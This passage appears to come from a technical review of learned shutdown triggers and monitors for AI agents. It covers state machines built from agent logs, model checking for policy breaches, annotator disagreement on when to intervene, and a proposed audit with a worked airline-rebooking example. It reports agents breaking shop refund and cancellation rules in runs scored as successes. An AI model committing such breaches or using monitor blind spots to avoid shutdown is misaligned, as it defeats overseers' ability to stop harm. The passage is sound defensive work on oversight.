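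The machine may not work as a trigger itself. On the website tasks, the researchers set a separate threshold for it that would keep alarms on successful runs within the 10% limit, and it never fired. Between 11% and 46% of successful runs passed through its riskiest state, so an alarm there would have exceeded the limit, and any lower threshold would have added more alarms.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that creates one state for each kind of action, plus a starting state. The method needs no outcome labels and takes less than a second, and it produced machines of 7 to 43 states from twelve datasets. But it usually drops any move between states that occurs only once in the data. This keeps the diagram tidy, but if only one failed shutdown has survived in the log, the diagram could omit it.

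### Rule violations in successful runs

A finite-state machine also allows model checking, in which a program searches every path through the machine for one that breaks a written rule. Huang and colleagues applied this to 359 runs in which agents handled orders for an online shop. The benchmark had scored 265 of them as successes and 94 as failures.

The researchers wrote five rules based on the shop's policies. For example, an agent may cancel an order only while it is pending, and a refund must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The machine can combine parts of different runs into a path that no agent took, so they confirmed each violation in the original logs. They found violations in 21 of the 265 successes (7.9%) and 19 of the 94 failures (20.2%). The rate among failures may be inflated, because they chose the rules after studying those failures.

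The count includes attempts that the shop's software rejected. In one successful run, the agent exchanged a pair of boots and then tried to return other items from the same order, which the policy no longer allowed. The software rejected the return, but the run still counted as a success because the customer had preferred the exchange. In five of the 21 successes, the software rejected nothing, so its checks had gaps.

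If a trigger had fired on all 21 runs with these violations, they would all have counted as false alarms under the benchmark's labels, using up about four-fifths of a 10% false-alarm allowance. A developer who tuned the trigger on those labels might raise the threshold until it no longer fired on these violations.

A developer can also check such rules while an agent is running. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) proposes rewriting each rule after every step so that it states what the agent still has to do or avoid. An alarm then comes with the rule the agent broke.

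### What a readable rule can hide

A learned rule can be easy to understand and still be biased. In the furniture-rental example, the rule "Stop the agent once it has sent a delete command" fires at step 7, when a shutdown barely helps. An engineer who knows how fast the database works would probably object, but someone without that knowledge would find nothing wrong, because the rule doesn't show which failures were missing from the logs.

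The merging step can hide the same problem. PrefixGuard's method compares how often runs fail, but not whether stopping them works. An agent about to send a delete command and an agent that has just sent it may have similar risks and be merged into one state, even though a shutdown would save only the first run. Rare situations are especially likely to be merged into common ones. By the formula above, a situation seen 25 times can merge with one seen 10,000 times even if their failure rates differ by 28 percentage points. A developer could reduce this problem by recording how many interventions occurred in each state and how many of them failed.

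Some triggers are readable from the start. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a trigger made of seven rules, with conditions such as repeated failed actions and tool errors. A running score rises by about 6.5% at each step where at least one rule applies and falls by about 23% at every other step. The trigger fires when the score reaches 100 times its starting value.

Under these published settings, the trigger cannot fire before step 73, even if a rule applies at every step from the beginning. That may be fine for saving computing costs on a coding agent that can take up to 500 steps, but it would not stop a deletion at step 7. An auditor can discover this without any test data, which is a good argument for readable rules.

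The trigger can also predict a failure without preventing it. Without the trigger, the agent solved 22 of 120 coding tasks kept out of training. The trigger stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones. This cut token use by 34% (tokens are the units of text that a model processes), and the success rate rose from 18.3% across all runs to 21.6% among those the trigger did not stop. But the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19, because the trigger stopped three successful runs and stopping the failing ones could not fix their bugs. The false-alarm rate of 13.6% is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 35%, because the test included only 22 successful runs.

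Chen and colleagues prove limits on the trigger's error rates, but the proof assumes that future successful runs resemble the logged successes and future failures resemble the logged failures. That assumption may not hold if the log is missing one kind of failure.

A readable rule can also match human judgments for the wrong reasons. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether language models can identify when an agent should ask for permission. Pochampally wrote a keyword rule after seeing the test questions, as a deliberate counterexample. It matched human annotators' judgments in 69.1% of cases, more often than eight of the ten models did. The benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one important feature, such as whether a deletion can be undone. The rule's decision changed in only 9 pairs (19%), compared with 46% to 71% for the models.

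A developer could test a shutdown trigger with pairs of logs that differ in only one detail, such as whether the agent has already sent the delete command. Making such pairs takes care. Pochampally reviewed 24 of them and found that 13 also differed in some other way.

### Do people agree on when to intervene?

An outcome label shows that a run failed but not when someone should have stepped in. Developers might therefore ask people to mark the right moment and train a trigger on those annotations. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested whether people agree on that moment.

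Three annotators read the same 56-action run, in which an agent fixed a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomers. Following the same written instructions, each marked the actions where someone should have made the agent pause, reflect on its approach or clarify what it was unsure about. One annotator initially marked 53 of the 56 actions "clarify". Modgil discarded those labels, explained that interventions should be rare, and had the annotator start again. The final labels still differed widely:

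| Annotator | Pause | Reflect | Clarify | Actions marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

No action was marked by all three annotators, and only six were marked by two. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and 0.667 is a common minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.047 for whether an action needed any intervention, 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106 for "clarify". The few "pause" labels were not informative. Annotators A and B agreed best, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure for two people) of 0.349. B and C agreed less often than chance would predict.

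Modgil also tried four kinds of automatic trigger. One estimated how frustrated a human programmer would be in the agent's place and fired when the estimate exceeded a set level. Across five runs, its three versions fired on 39% to 83% of actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents' failure to recover, but later issued a correction explaining that the software could not register a recovery, so the estimated frustration could only rise. Two others looked for patterns such as repeated errors or for telling phrases in the agent's reasoning.

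The fourth kind used language models as judges. The smallest model never recommended an intervention. Larger ones did, but their best F1 score against one annotator's labels was 0.22 in the main comparison. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, with a maximum of 1. These scores are also unstable, since repeating one test under identical conditions changed its score from 0.55 to 0.22.

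Modgil concludes that it makes little sense to optimise a trigger against one person's labels. That seems right, although three people and one run are too few to show how much annotators disagree in general. The agent also eventually fixed the bug, so it needed no intervention if success is the standard. People might agree more about a dangerous action than about an agent that is merely struggling.

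Other studies find more agreement. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, an annotator's decisions on 60 runs matched those of a rule-based program with a kappa of 0.900. Pochampally's three annotators reached an alpha of 0.543 on whether an agent should act or hold back. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a precisely defined question probably helps. In a second check of 60 runs in *Human Interventions as Labels*, just three typing errors had lowered kappa from 0.921 to 0.791.

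The question put to the annotator matters as much as the level of agreement. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) asks GPT-5.5 whether intervening would make success more likely than letting the agent continue, and instructs it to leave the agent alone if the agent is already correcting its own mistake. This is the right question for a trigger, but as with the natural failures in AFTraj-2K, the answer is only a model's judgment, which paired runs could check.

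### An audit procedure

No single study provides a complete audit for this bias. The following procedure is a synthesis of the methods discussed so far, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole:

1. Account for every episode that is missing from the training data, by reconciling the counts of interventions and harms.
2. Read the conditions under which the trigger fires. If they come from an extracted machine, compare them with the trigger's real alarms.
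3. Test the trigger on failed interventions that it did not see in training. Set aside the same share of successful ones, since removing only failures would recreate the bias.
4. Compare the time between the alarm and the harm with the time the safety action needs.
5. Make the first action fail in a drill and see what happens next.
6. Report the harm averted per firing beside recall and the false-alarm rate. This is the average of *h*₀ − *h*₁ over the situations in which the trigger fires.
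7. Repeat the audit whenever the trigger is retrained.

Suppose a travel agency uses an agent to rebook passengers after airlines cancel flights. A run is harmful if the agent cancels a valid ticket without replacing it. In tests, the agency's trigger catches 90% of harmful runs and raises false alarms in 8% of harmless ones. The agent has been shut down 400 times. The training data contain 360 of these shutdowns, and 8 of those failed (2.2%). The agency finds the other 40 in its incident files, and all of them failed, so the true failure rate is 48 in 400, or 12%.

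Reading the trigger's rule reveals that it fires on two signs. The early sign is that the agent opens the wrong passenger's booking. The late sign is that it has already sent the airline a cancellation. The agency uses older runs without a trigger, and tests in a sandbox, to estimate how often harm would follow each sign if nobody intervened:

| | Early sign | Late sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns | 300 | 100 |
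| Failed shutdowns in the training data | 2 of 296 | 6 of 64 |
| Failed shutdowns in the complete data | 6 of 300 | 42 of 100 |
| Harm without a shutdown | 40% | 60% |
| **Apparent harm averted per 100 firings** | **39** | **51** |
| **Actual harm averted per 100 firings** | **38** | **18** |

The training data make late shutdowns look more useful than early ones, even though late shutdowns prevent less than half as much harm. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not reveal this, because an alarm counts as correct whichever warning sign triggered it.

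Most of the failures were due to timing. A shutdown takes up to five seconds, and in the 42 failed late shutdowns the airline processed the cancellation before the agent stopped. If a shutdown costs a twentieth as much as a lost ticket, the late sign is still worth keeping as a backup, but the agency should try to catch more of these runs at the early sign.

A drill then shows that nothing happens after a failed shutdown, even though the airline will restore a ticket if someone calls within an hour. The agency adds a step that escalates failed shutdowns to a member of staff.

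Before retraining, the agency sets aside a quarter of the complete data, including 12 failed shutdowns and 88 successful ones. It replays the logs of the 12 failures up to the original shutdown. In 9 of them, the new trigger fires more than five seconds before the agent sends the cancellation. That is encouraging, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The test shows that the trigger fires earlier, but the agency would need a sandbox to find out whether the earlier shutdowns work.

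The seventh step is necessary because retraining can change a trigger's timing even if the data stay the same. Huang and colleagues trained three versions of one of their machines with different random seeds. They then replayed a run in which an agent gave the same refusal six times instead of doing its task. Two versions raised an alarm at the run's first step, and the third only when the run ended.
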